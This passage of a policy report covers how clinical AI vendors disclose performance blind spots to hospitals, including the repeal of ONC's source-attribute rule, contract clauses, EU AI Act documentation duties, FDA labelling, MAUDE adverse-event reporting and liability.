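| How someone monitors the AI's performance | 78% |
| Explanations and references for its decisions | 78% |
| Performance and validation data | 72% |
| Example uses with expected outputs | 70% |

Neither survey measures whether anyone would read the information, and a doctor can easily say that validation data would be useful without later reading it. CHAI's members also chose to join an organisation that promotes responsible AI, so their 90% figure doesn't represent American hospitals.

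Two reports of actual behaviour are more relevant. According to the California letter, CHAI introduced its card in 36 health systems during 2025, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. Leaders of 15 health systems also described their product evaluations to CHAI, so those systems evidently had staff who read documents. But the health systems in both reports are probably better resourced than most. The reports show that some organisations have the readers the opponents describe, but not that a small rural hospital does.

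Small hospitals may need a standard label most, since they have the fewest people to investigate a product themselves, but they may also be the least likely to have anyone to read it. AMIA warns that once a feature is no longer required for certification, developers can sell it separately, and smaller or poorer hospitals may not be able to afford it. This warning is about the whole proposal, but it could apply to source attributes if companies start charging for detailed documentation.

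### The usage data that would have settled it

ONC could have tested its claim fairly easily, because the attributes were inside the software and a records system can log who opens a page and when. HTI-1 already required something similar for rule-based alerts, which are simpler tools. The software had to let clinicians give feedback on the alerts and had to export that feedback with the action taken, the user, the date and the location. ONC's guide describes no equivalent record for the source attributes.

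A simple count of views would have been misleading, though. Suppose a hospital has 30 predictive tools, a committee of eight and 2,000 clinicians. If each committee member reads every entry once a year and nobody else reads any, the log will show 240 views, or about one for every eight clinicians. This is what the opponents say should happen, even though the low count looks like failure. The log would have to separate views by the reader's job and by whether the view came before a decision.

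| What to measure | If nobody uses the attributes | If governance staff use them |
|---|---|---|
| Views during patient care | Very few | Very few |
| Views by purchasing and safety staff | Very few | Many before a purchase or an update |
| Use of tools with "unknown" under external validation | As common as for other tools | Less common, or only after a local test |
| Changes to thresholds or permitted uses | Unrelated to the entries | More common after staff read about a limitation |

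The first row is the same on both accounts, so evidence that clinicians don't open the attributes during care can't decide between them. The last two rows matter most. A committee might open every entry because its procedures require it, then buy the product anyway. On the other hand, staff may copy the entries into their own review documents, where no log would record further reading. Interviews with a sample of committees could reveal both practices.

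ONC could have tested its strongest claim, that nobody used the attributes, with a random sample of only 100 hospitals. If none of them had opened an attribute, the true share of hospitals that had done so would probably be below about 3%, which would have been strong evidence for the repeal. If 40 had opened them before buying a tool, the claim would have been shown to be false, and the remaining question would have been whether reading the attributes changed any decisions.

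ONC also had a way to collect such figures nationally through its programme's "Insights" reports, in which developers provide measures of how people use certified software. But according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a fact sheet on the proposal, ONC limited these reports from April 2025 to a single measure, which concerns apps that exchange health data. ONC could have added a measure on source attributes in the year before it cited the lack of evidence about them.

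A better study would have looked at the effects of the attributes as well as their use. ONC could have compared purchases of similar tools with complete and incomplete entries, or asked some hospitals to review the attributes before each purchase and tracked what they bought. The $3 billion estimate for sepsis depended on hospitals choosing models that catch more cases, so whether hospitals chose such models was the natural outcome to measure.

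### What a hospital can still demand

The repeal does not prevent a hospital from asking for the same information. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the 31 attributes in the purchase contract and again with every model update. Developers of certified software should be able to supply them cheaply at first because, as AMIA points out, they have already done the work needed to comply and the remaining cost is upkeep. A hospital would be wise to save the existing entries before late December, because after that the certification programme will no longer require developers to keep them available.

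A contract can also go further than HTI-1 did. It can cover an imaging program or a chatbot from a company outside the certification programme, and it can ask about the subgroups that matter to that hospital. A clause might read:

> Before purchase and before each update, the vendor will state, for every subgroup in the attached list, how many cases it tested and how many the product got right. If it has not tested a subgroup, it will write "not tested". If it learns of a subgroup on which the product does much worse than average, it will tell the hospital within 30 days.

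For a stroke program, the list could include blockages in the M2 segment and at the back of the brain. For a sepsis alert, it could include patients for whom nobody has yet ordered cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids. The words "not tested" close the loophole that the word "known" leaves in CHAI's card. The 30-day notice covers blind spots discovered after the sale.

The hospital should also secure the right to run the model silently on its own patients and to get the model's past scores, with the time of each one. It could then repeat the kind of check that Kamran and colleagues made on Epic's model. A vendor that knows its customers can make this check has more reason to report the weakness itself.

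According to ONC's guide, hospitals could publicly discuss and criticise source attributes under the certification programme because users could see them in the software. But information a company shares privately during a sale may come with a confidentiality clause. If every hospital signs one, a blind spot that one hospital discovers may stay unknown to the others. The contract should therefore let each hospital share test results and documented limitations with other hospitals.

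The main weakness of contracts is unequal bargaining power. A 50-hospital system can reject a vendor that refuses to answer, while a small hospital that depends on its records company may have to accept the standard terms. Separate contracts also produce answers in different formats, which makes products harder to compare. Hospitals could reduce both problems by agreeing on one list of questions and sending it to every vendor. The old list of 31 attributes is a reasonable starting point because records companies already know it, though hospitals would need to add results by disease subtype.

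Even a complete set of answers goes out of date, and the repeal also ends the developer's duty under the certification programme to keep managing a tool's risks. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to keep their own record of the alerts staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. It gives the example of a pilot in which AI helps decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review of the rest raised the total to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. The public learned this only because the government had kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, obtained them through a lawsuit. A hospital that records its own reversals by type of case can look for the same pattern in a sepsis alert or a scan reader.

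## What the EU AI Act requires deployers to be told

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts into law much of what American hospitals will have to negotiate after the repeal, but most of it does not apply yet. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The developer of a "high-risk" system (the "provider" in the Act) must give the deployer instructions that include the system's limitations, and the deployer must follow those instructions.

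An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device or other regulated product that needs an outside body's approval, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as triaging emergency patients or helping judges research and apply the law. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the first reason may exclude only a narrow category of medical devices that manufacturers can certify themselves.

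Legal research tools for law firms fit neither description, so the Act gives a law firm no right to instructions about overruled cases. The same product probably becomes high-risk if a vendor sells it to a court for its judges.

### Article 13, item by item

Article 13 requires instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and lists the minimum they must contain (European Commission, *Article 13*, consolidated text).

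| Item | What the instructions must give | How it could bring out a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The developer's identity and contact details | The deployer knows where to report one |
| (b)(i) | The intended purpose | The developer can exclude the weak category |
| (b)(ii) | The tested and expected accuracy, and known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it | Covers it if a type of case is a "circumstance" |
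| (b)(iii) | Known or foreseeable circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Covers it if the errors could do such harm |
| (b)(iv) | Where applicable, features that help explain the output | Could show reliance on a proxy |
| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for specific persons or groups | Covers it if the category is a group of people |
| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, details of the input, training and test data | Could show that the category was rare or absent |
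| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, help with interpreting the output | Could warn against relying on a negative result |
| (c) | Changes the developer planned in advance | Could announce a repair |
| (d) | Human oversight measures | Could send weak cases to a person |
| (e) | Hardware, expected lifetime and maintenance | Little |
| (f) | Where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs | Helps the deployer look for errors |

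The word "including" introduces the seven items under (b), so they are examples of the system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance". A developer that knows of a serious blind spot therefore can't leave it out just because it fits none of the seven.

The accuracy item requires the developer to name its measures and report the level it tested, but a single average could satisfy this requirement.

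### Whether a type of illness is a group of people

Item (v) is the only one that expressly calls for information about performance on part of the population. The wording doesn't limit "groups of persons" to age, sex or ethnicity, so it probably also covers clinical groups on whom the system is used, such as patients in hospital triage who have a heart attack without chest pain. A developer that didn't report separate results for these patients has a better defence in the phrase "when appropriate", which leaves room to argue that the results weren't needed.

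Item (v) covers a system's performance on specific people or groups, which makes it harder to apply to a legal category such as overruled precedents. It could apply if a judge's research tool did badly on cases brought by asylum seekers.

Items (ii) and (iii) avoid this difficulty because they concern circumstances. Item (iii) is the best fit in medicine, since a tool that misses heart attacks endangers health even when staff use it as intended. Item (iii) could also cover a tool for judges that relies on overruled cases, because such errors may threaten the right to a fair trial.

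Item (iii) also covers what is "foreseeable", whereas the limitations field on CHAI's card covers only what is "known". A developer that never tested patients without chest pain would still have to consider them under item (iii), because doctors have long known that some heart attacks cause no chest pain. Read literally, the phrase "known and foreseeable" in item (ii) requires both, though this may just be careless drafting.

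But neither item clearly requires a figure for the weak category. A developer could write that accuracy "may be lower in patients with atypical symptoms" without disclosing that the tool misses almost half of them. A hospital would have to argue that such instructions are not "complete", or rely on item (v). No court has had to rule on the question because Article 13 doesn't apply yet.

### What a deployer must do once it knows

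The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital must take measures to use the system according to the instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.

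The hospital therefore becomes partly responsible for any gap the developer discloses. If the instructions require staff to check every patient without chest pain, whatever the tool's output, a hospital that makes no arrangements for this breaches Article 26. If the instructions omit the gap, a hospital that follows them has a good defence, while the developer may have breached Article 13.

Unlike a voluntary model card, this gives developers a reason to disclose. It also gives them a reason to warn too broadly, since even "Use clinical judgement in all unusual cases" shifts responsibility to the hospital. The Act discourages such warnings by requiring concise and clear instructions. Article 9 also discourages them, because it requires developers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. A warning can't replace a repair that the developer could reasonably have made. The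 Act leaves liability law to determine who compensates an injured patient.

Deployers must also report problems they find. If a hospital has reason to think that the system may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the developer or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report a serious incident immediately. A confidentiality clause is therefore less likely to keep a blind spot that one hospital discovers secret.

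The duty to suspend could discourage hospitals from examining their own results, because a hospital that does so may have to switch off a tool that still helps most patients. The monitoring duty limits how far hospitals can avoid this, but it depends on the developer's instructions. If those describe the logs vaguely, hospitals will monitor less.

### Instructions for an imaginary triage tool

Consider a tool that ranks adults by urgency when they arrive at an emergency department. It works well for heart attacks with chest pain but poorly for those that cause only breathlessness, nausea or fainting. Adequate instructions might include the following entries. **All the figures are invented.**

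| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Ranks adults by urgency on arrival. Not for ruling out a heart attack. |
| Accuracy | Gave high priority to 870 of 1,000 patients having a heart attack (87%). |
| Circumstances that affect accuracy | Much less accurate if the patient has no chest pain. |
| Risk to health | A patient having a heart attack without chest pain may wait too long for treatment. |
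| Performance for groups | With chest pain: 760 of 800, or 95% (95% confidence interval: 93% to 96%). Without: 110 of 200, or 55% (48% to 62%). |
| Test data | Three hospitals. Not tested: patients who could not describe their symptoms. |
| Interpreting the output | Low priority is only weak evidence against a heart attack in a patient without chest pain. |
| Human oversight | A nurse assesses every patient with breathlessness, nausea or fainting but no chest pain, and decides whether to order a heart tracing. |
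| Logs | How to list low-priority patients whom doctors later diagnosed with a heart attack. |

Patients without chest pain account for a fifth of the heart attacks in this test but 90 of the 130 misses. The nurse can ask about chest pain when a patient arrives, but the advice may apply to many patients because nausea and breathlessness are common.

The instructions would have to describe the risk even if the developer excluded patients without chest pain from the intended purpose. Item (iii) covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and because this tool ranks everyone who comes in, the developer can easily foresee that staff will use it on the excluded patients too. The exclusion would be reasonable for a tool that staff open only for selected patients.

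### What developers of general-purpose models must pass on

If a company builds this triage tool on a general-purpose language model, Article 53 of the Act requires the model's developer to give the company documentation that lets it understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and meet its own obligations.

Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and size, the formats and maximum length of its inputs and outputs, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data. No item specifically covers limitations or test results.

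Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code's Model Documentation Form has entries for intended or prohibited uses, but it also lacks one for the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. A developer's system card may well contain more than the form.

The code partly makes up for this by letting companies ask questions. Developers that sign the code promise to provide further information, normally within 14 days, if a company needs it to understand limitations relevant to its product. The maker of the triage tool could ask how often the model underrates heart attacks without chest pain. But the maker has to think of the question, and a developer that has never tested this may have no answer.

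The strongest wording is in Article 25, as amended in 2026. It applies when, for example, a company gives someone else's AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original developer must then, where relevant, inform the company about "known limitations and failure modes", according to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. But a developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

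Article 25 also requires the maker of a high-risk system and whoever supplies a model for it to specify, in a written agreement, the information the maker needs to comply with the Act. This agreement could be more useful to the maker of the triage tool than the form, because the maker can put its own list of subgroups in it. The free and open-source exemption from this rule does not cover general-purpose models.

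### What applies now

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. It cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national regulators as the main reasons.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Deployers and developers support their staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
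| Developers document general-purpose models for companies that build on them (Article 53) | Since 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market at that date |
| Articles 13, 25 and 26 for Annex III systems, such as emergency triage | From 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| The same articles for medical devices | From 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Article 4 now requires deployers to take measures that support AI literacy, rather than to ensure a sufficient level of it.

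The imaginary triage tool could fall under either of the last two rows. Triage software that is not a medical device belongs in Annex III, as MedDeviceGuide notes. If the tool is also a medical device, the amended Act sets which approval procedure the developer must follow, but its article on dates doesn't specify which date applies. A cautious developer would prepare for the earlier date.

A company that sells the first unit of a device before the rules start to apply can keep selling the same device without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A stroke program launched in July 2028 might therefore never need Article 13 instructions. That will depend largely on whether retraining the program counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

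Medical devices were nearly removed from the high-risk rules. Taylor Wessing reports that industry associations wanted AI requirements to apply to devices only through medical device law, and that the European Parliament had proposed such a change. The final compromise did not include it. But by 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit for products whose own laws protect people at least as well. It can limit Article 13 but not Article 26.

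Hospitals would still get instructions under such a limit, because medical device law already requires manufacturers to describe a device's performance and remaining risks. But they could lose the specific information the Act requires on foreseeable circumstances and groups, unless the Commission finds equivalents. A separate proposal of December 2025 would go further and make medical device law the main regime for AI devices, according to Mondaq.

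Developers also lack detailed guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but only one such standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how the bodies write these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

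The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are meant to help companies decide whether a system is high-risk. They are not binding, and the final version is due by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The Commission plans separate guidelines on what developers and deployers of high-risk systems must do. Those would be the natural place to say whether patients with a particular type of heart attack count as a "group of persons".

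### What clinicians want from manufacturers

*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 55 people in Denmark, Germany, Poland and Sweden, including doctors, hospital managers, IT staff and AI developers. The interviews were part of the CAIDX project and took place between November 2023 and April 2024, before the Act came into force.

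The researchers compiled the questions that potential users want vendors to answer about a tool's purpose, performance, underlying data, limitations, possible misuse and added value over the best existing method, as well as how the developer validated it and which features it relied on. Article 13 covers all of these at least partly, except the added value.

The interviews don't show how much of this information manufacturers already supply. Goerss and colleagues write, citing an earlier study, that doctors lack relevant information from manufacturers. They recommend a compulsory standard document like the leaflet that comes with medicines.

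Better instructions may not reach the people who need them. One radiologist had no time to check AI tools and assumed that "every icon that lands on my desktop has been checked" by someone responsible. Many doctors expect the hospital or the manufacturer to have checked the tools, according to Goerss and colleagues, who call the result a dangerous gap in responsibility. Hospitals sometimes leave doctors out of the early stages of a purchase to save the doctors time. The instructions for the triage tool could then go to a purchasing department where nobody realises how serious the line about chest pain is.

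The researchers interviewed more doctors than nurses. They recruited people through their own professional networks, so AI enthusiasts may be overrepresented. They formally analyzed only the material from Rostock, Germany, which researchers at the other sites compared with their own findings.

A urologist in the study wanted a "More Information" button for cases where the result is in doubt. Article 13 allows digital instructions, so a developer could put the warning about chest pain behind such a button. But a nurse who doesn't doubt a low-priority result would have no reason to press it, so the warning should appear on the screen whenever she records one of the listed symptoms without chest pain.

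## Device labels and failure reports at the US Food and Drug Administration

In the United States, the closest equivalent to the EU's instructions is a medical device's labelling, which includes the manual and any other written material that comes with the device. The FDA reviews the labelling when a developer applies to sell a device. Unlike the records software rule, this review covers a stroke program that a hospital buys from a separate company.

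### What the label should contain

Federal rules already require labelling that lets a doctor use a device safely. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is nonbinding draft guidance on how AI devices could meet that requirement.

The FDA says developers should explain how the device performs across "important subgroups". Its examples include sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, location and data collection equipment. Every performance figure should have a confidence interval. If a hospital can choose between alert thresholds, the label should give results for each one, including subgroup results where applicable.

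This is more specific than Article 13 of the EU's AI Act. A developer that reported results by severity would have disclosed the weakness on subtle hip fractures described earlier. It could still have left out results for pneumothorax without a chest drain, because that isn't a level of severity and the developer largely decides what else is important. A developer also can't report on a subgroup it has never labelled, a problem known as hidden stratification.

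The label should also describe "all known limitations", even those too mild for a formal warning. The FDA's example is a model trained on data from only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. Users may benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that form as a diagnosis. But the model may fail to suggest the rare form when a patient has it, and then nothing on the screen reminds the doctor of the limitation. The word "known" leaves the same loophole as in CHAI's card.

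The draft is better on who should get the information. It counts administrators as users if they decide how to deploy a device, and it suggests on-screen messages so that warnings appear when people need them. A model card is optional, but the draft includes a completed example.

### Nearly two years as a draft

The FDA's website still marks the guidance "Not for implementation". For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Draft guidance on generative AI is on the same priority list.

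The agency's only publication on generative AI so far is a discussion paper, released on 18 August 2026. According to the FDA's web page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency expects. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Hospitals that use a general-purpose chatbot therefore have no FDA-reviewed label to consult.

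The paper sorts products by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the paper considers testing modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A developer would first run the product on standard test cases, then confirm the results in a clinical setting, for example by running it silently on real patients.

Two of the paper's ideas could affect what hospitals learn about blind spots. The first is that developers of the general-purpose models inside these products could voluntarily file information about a model with the FDA, such as a model card, and device makers could refer to the file with its owner's permission. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the device maker would still have to evaluate the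 finished product. The file might help the FDA ask better questions, but hospitals would benefit only if the answers appeared on the label.

Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes the second idea, which is to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after sale. A good argument for this is that some failures appear only in ordinary use. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has noted that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device behaves in a changing clinical environment. But a label written at launch would then contain less information, and patients would depend more on hospitals noticing and reporting failures. Lenz adds that the FDA's device centre has suggested this approach before but has been reluctant to adopt it in practice.

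The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports sorting products by risk but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

### What the public summaries leave out

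Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA then publishes a summary of the evidence, which a hospital can read before it contacts the vendor.

Few summaries give results by subgroup. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined 130 AI devices in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* and found that only 17 (13%) had public documents showing that the developer had considered performance in demographic subgroups. Windecker and colleagues (2025) looked at 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, and 505 of them had a clinical performance study in the summary. Of those 505, 145 (29%) had data by sex and 117 (23%) addressed age groups, or 16% and 13% of all 903 devices.

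These figures don't cover subtypes of disease, which developers probably report even less often. But a developer may have left subgroup results out of the summary and still given them to the FDA or put them in the manual.

Independent research fills few of the gaps. Lunde (2026) searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been studied for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The studies often had small, homogeneous patient groups and limited subgroup analyses.

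### A correct figure that misleads

A figure on a label can also mislead a hospital even if it was accurate in the developer's test. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* (Kiefer, Kopp and colleagues, 2023) tested a Siemens program that looks for bleeding in the brain. The product specification gave a positive predictive value of 94.1%, so about one alarm in 17 would be false. At a trauma department in Erlangen, Germany, the value was 56.7%, so more than two in five alarms were false.

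| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 51 | 39 | 90 |
| No alarm | 1 | 341 | 342 |
| Total | 52 | 380 | 432 |

About half the scans in the vendor's data showed a bleed, compared with 12% in Erlangen. The effect of that difference is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of patients with a bleed for each patient without one:

odds after an alarm = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

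The last part of the formula, the positive likelihood ratio, measures how much an alarm raises the odds of a bleed. It doesn't depend on how common bleeds are as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the vendor's data, the odds were about 1 before an alarm. The positive predictive value was 94.1%, so the odds after an alarm were 0.941 / 0.059, or 15.9, and the likelihood ratio was also about 15.9.

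In Erlangen, the odds before an alarm were 52 / 380, or 0.137. If the program had matched its specification exactly, the odds after an alarm would have been 0.137 × 15.9, or 2.18, which corresponds to a positive predictive value of 2.18 / 3.18, or 68.6%.

So the lower prevalence alone would reduce the figure from 94.1% to 68.6%, about two thirds of its 37.4-point fall. The rest comes from a lower likelihood ratio, which was only 9.6 in Erlangen because the program raised more false alarms among patients without a bleed.

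The split depends on which change comes first in the calculation. The table shows the positive predictive value for each combination.

| | Half of scans show a bleed | 12% of scans show a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance as in the specification | 94.1% | 68.6% |
| Performance as in Erlangen | 90.5% | 56.7% |

If performance is held at Erlangen's level in both settings, the change in prevalence alone lowers the figure from 90.5% to 56.7%, about 90% of the total fall. Prevalence accounts for most of the fall in both calculations.

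The remainder may not reflect a real weakness. With only 90 alarms, the underlying positive predictive value in Erlangen could plausibly be between 46% and 67%. The vendor also said only that "about half" of its scans showed a bleed. If the share was 55%, the expected figure in Erlangen would be 64%, which is within that range. Kiefer and colleagues suspect that the program mistook small calcium deposits, which are common in older people, for bleeding. Excluding scans with motion blur and similar faults hardly changed the result.

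A hospital could have predicted most of the fall if the label had given the prevalence in the test data. The FDA's draft gives positive predictive value as an example of a suitable measure, but its list for labels doesn't expressly include prevalence. It does mention likelihood ratios. With a ratio of 15.9 and its own share of positive scans, a hospital could calculate this in a minute.

The program caught 51 of the 52 bleeds, so the extra false alarms are not a blind spot in the sense used here. The bleed it missed measured 4 by 2 millimetres. But only one of the 52 patients had an epidural bleed, which lies between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. The program's high overall sensitivity in this test is therefore almost no evidence of how well it detects epidural bleeds, and a hospital might learn of a weakness there only after a patient was harmed.

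### How a report gets into MAUDE

The FDA collects reports of device failures in a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. A manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, normally within 30 days. It must also report any malfunction that would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They don't have to report malfunctions that harmed nobody. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

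The form works well for a broken machine but poorly for a program that misses one type of case.

| What the report covers | A broken infusion pump | A program that misses a subtype |
|---|---|---|
| The device | The serial number identifies the faulty pump | Every copy has the same weakness |
| The event | The pump stopped on a certain day | The program ran normally and raised no alarm |
| The harm | The patient didn't get the drug | A late diagnosis, which staff may not connect to the program |
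| The manufacturer's examination | An engineer finds a worn part | The program gives the same answer again |

A missed case may not count as a malfunction. The rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If a stroke program has a stated sensitivity of 87%, its developer expects it to miss 13 of every 100 blockages, so a single miss is consistent with the specification. The program departs from what the hospital was led to expect only when the misses cluster in one category, which nobody can see from a single report.

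Often nobody has a reason to report a failure. If the radiologist finds a blockage that the program missed, the patient comes to no harm. If the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may never discover the error. The reporting rules do cover injuries from inadequate labelling, but someone first has to realise that the label should have included a warning.

Even many MAUDE reports don't give an error rate, because the database doesn't record how many patients the device was used on. Ten missed M2 blockages could be ten out of 20 or out of 2,000.

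The FDA's draft guidance leaves these reporting rules as they are. It recommends that developers plan how to monitor performance after sale. In September 2025, the agency also asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in practice. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this request created no new expectations.

### What the reports and recalls show

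Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 adverse event reports for 823 cleared AI devices between 2010 and 2023. That averages just over one report per device, although many of the devices were on sale for only part of that time. A handful of products accounted for the great majority of the reports, so most devices had few or none.

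Babic and colleagues conclude that the reporting system is not equipped to assess these devices, although such a low number could also mean that the devices are very safe. They argue that the system was not designed to capture problems particular to AI, such as a model that performs worse because a hospital's patients differ from those in the model's training data. The Erlangen department's situation fits that description fairly well, and nothing there would obviously have led to a report.

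Recalls are more informative, because a company issues one only after deciding that something needs correcting. For software, a recall often means an update or a new warning rather than a return of the product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, which suggests that testing before sale missed problems that soon appeared in use. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. This category can include ordinary software bugs that affect every patient, so it doesn't show how many recalls involved a blind spot.

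Reuters' investigation *As AI enters the operating room* (2026) counted 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the agency's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Many of the rest may have been unrelated to AI, since the list includes machines in which AI is only one component.

The investigation's main example is TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Before TruDi's maker added AI in 2021, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. By November 2025, it had received at least 100 more reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people had been injured. These numbers justify an investigation but don't show that the AI was at fault. Use of the system may have grown, and a report to MAUDE shows only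 that someone suspected a connection. The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence of one.

One of the more specific reports concerns Sonio Detect, a program that identifies parts of the fetus in ultrasound images. In June 2025, someone reported that its algorithm labels fetal structures wrongly and associates them with the wrong body parts, but did not allege that a patient had been harmed. Samsung Medison, which owns the program, told Reuters that the report didn't indicate a safety problem.

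Another clinic could find this report by searching MAUDE, but the reporting rules didn't require anyone to send it to other users, who would normally hear directly only if the company issued a recall or a safety notice. As Reuters describes it, the complaint was about a type of error and didn't include the structures involved, the stage of pregnancy or the number of scans. A clinic that found the report therefore couldn't tell which images to check, and Samsung Medison couldn't easily prove the complaint wrong.

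The existing rules allow a hospital to submit a better report, because the form has space for a written account. The hospital could write, with its own figures in place of these invented ones, "Over six months, version 4.2 flagged 9 of 21 M2 blockages and 48 of 51 M1 blockages." Another hospital would then be able to repeat the count. But such a report takes staff time, mainly benefits other hospitals, and creates a public record that the hospital relied on a program with a serious weakness.

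### Liability for an undisclosed gap

US product liability law varies by state, but a manufacturer generally has a duty to warn of risks it knew or should have known about. FDA clearance through the 510(k) process usually doesn't protect a manufacturer from failure-to-warn claims, but the stricter premarket approval often does.

In principle, this duty encourages disclosure. For medical devices that only professionals use, a manufacturer can usually meet it by warning the doctor, who then has to use the warning sensibly. So a developer that discloses that its program misses many M2 blockages shifts some of the risk of a lawsuit to the hospital and the radiologist. It would have little defence if it knew and said nothing. The duty also covers what a developer "should have known", so a developer can't safely avoid it by refusing to test an obviously important subgroup.

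The same duty can discourage a developer from looking for less obvious gaps. A test result showing a weakness is evidence that the developer knew about it, and a patient's lawyer can demand the document. If nobody tested the subgroup, the lawyer has to persuade a court that a reasonable developer would have, which is harder for a subgroup few people had thought of, such as patients with chest drains. Fear of lawsuits also encourages vague warnings, much as the EU's Act does. A rule that gave developers some protection from lawsuits over weaknesses they tested for and reported with numbers would improve these incentives, but it could leave injured patients without compensation.

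In comments to the FDA on generative AI in October 2026, groups representing doctors and hospitals argued that technology companies should be accountable for the safety and performance of their devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes this as a lobbying effort, and the groups' members clearly stand to gain from it.

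They are right about much of the evaluation. Only the developer knows the training data, and it can combine results from hundreds of hospitals to find a weakness in a rare subtype. It can also repair the model. But the developer of the Siemens program couldn't have known that only 12% of scans in the Erlangen department would show a bleed. A hospital has to apply the developer's figures to its own patients, which it can do only if the label includes those figures.

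A November 2026 issue brief from the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The AMA says doctors should not have to be the last safeguard for patients, because they have little control over how others build and deploy the AI.

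Responsibility for blind spots could sensibly be divided according to who could have known about them. The developer would be responsible for a gap that it found or should have found and didn't disclose, and the hospital for a disclosed gap that it made no arrangements to cover. A radiologist would be responsible for ignoring a clear warning about the scan in front of them, but that is fair only if the warning reached them in a form that people can act on during a shift.

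## Experiments on telling people where an AI fails

A warning on a radiologist's screen is useful only if it changes decisions that would otherwise be wrong. Over-reliance means following an AI's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. Under-reliance means rejecting an output that is right. A warning that makes people suspicious of everything reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, so a good experiment on warnings has to count both kinds of mistake. Most warnings target over-reliance, but *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of AI second opinions in which under-reliance was more common and more harmful.

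### Behaviour descriptions

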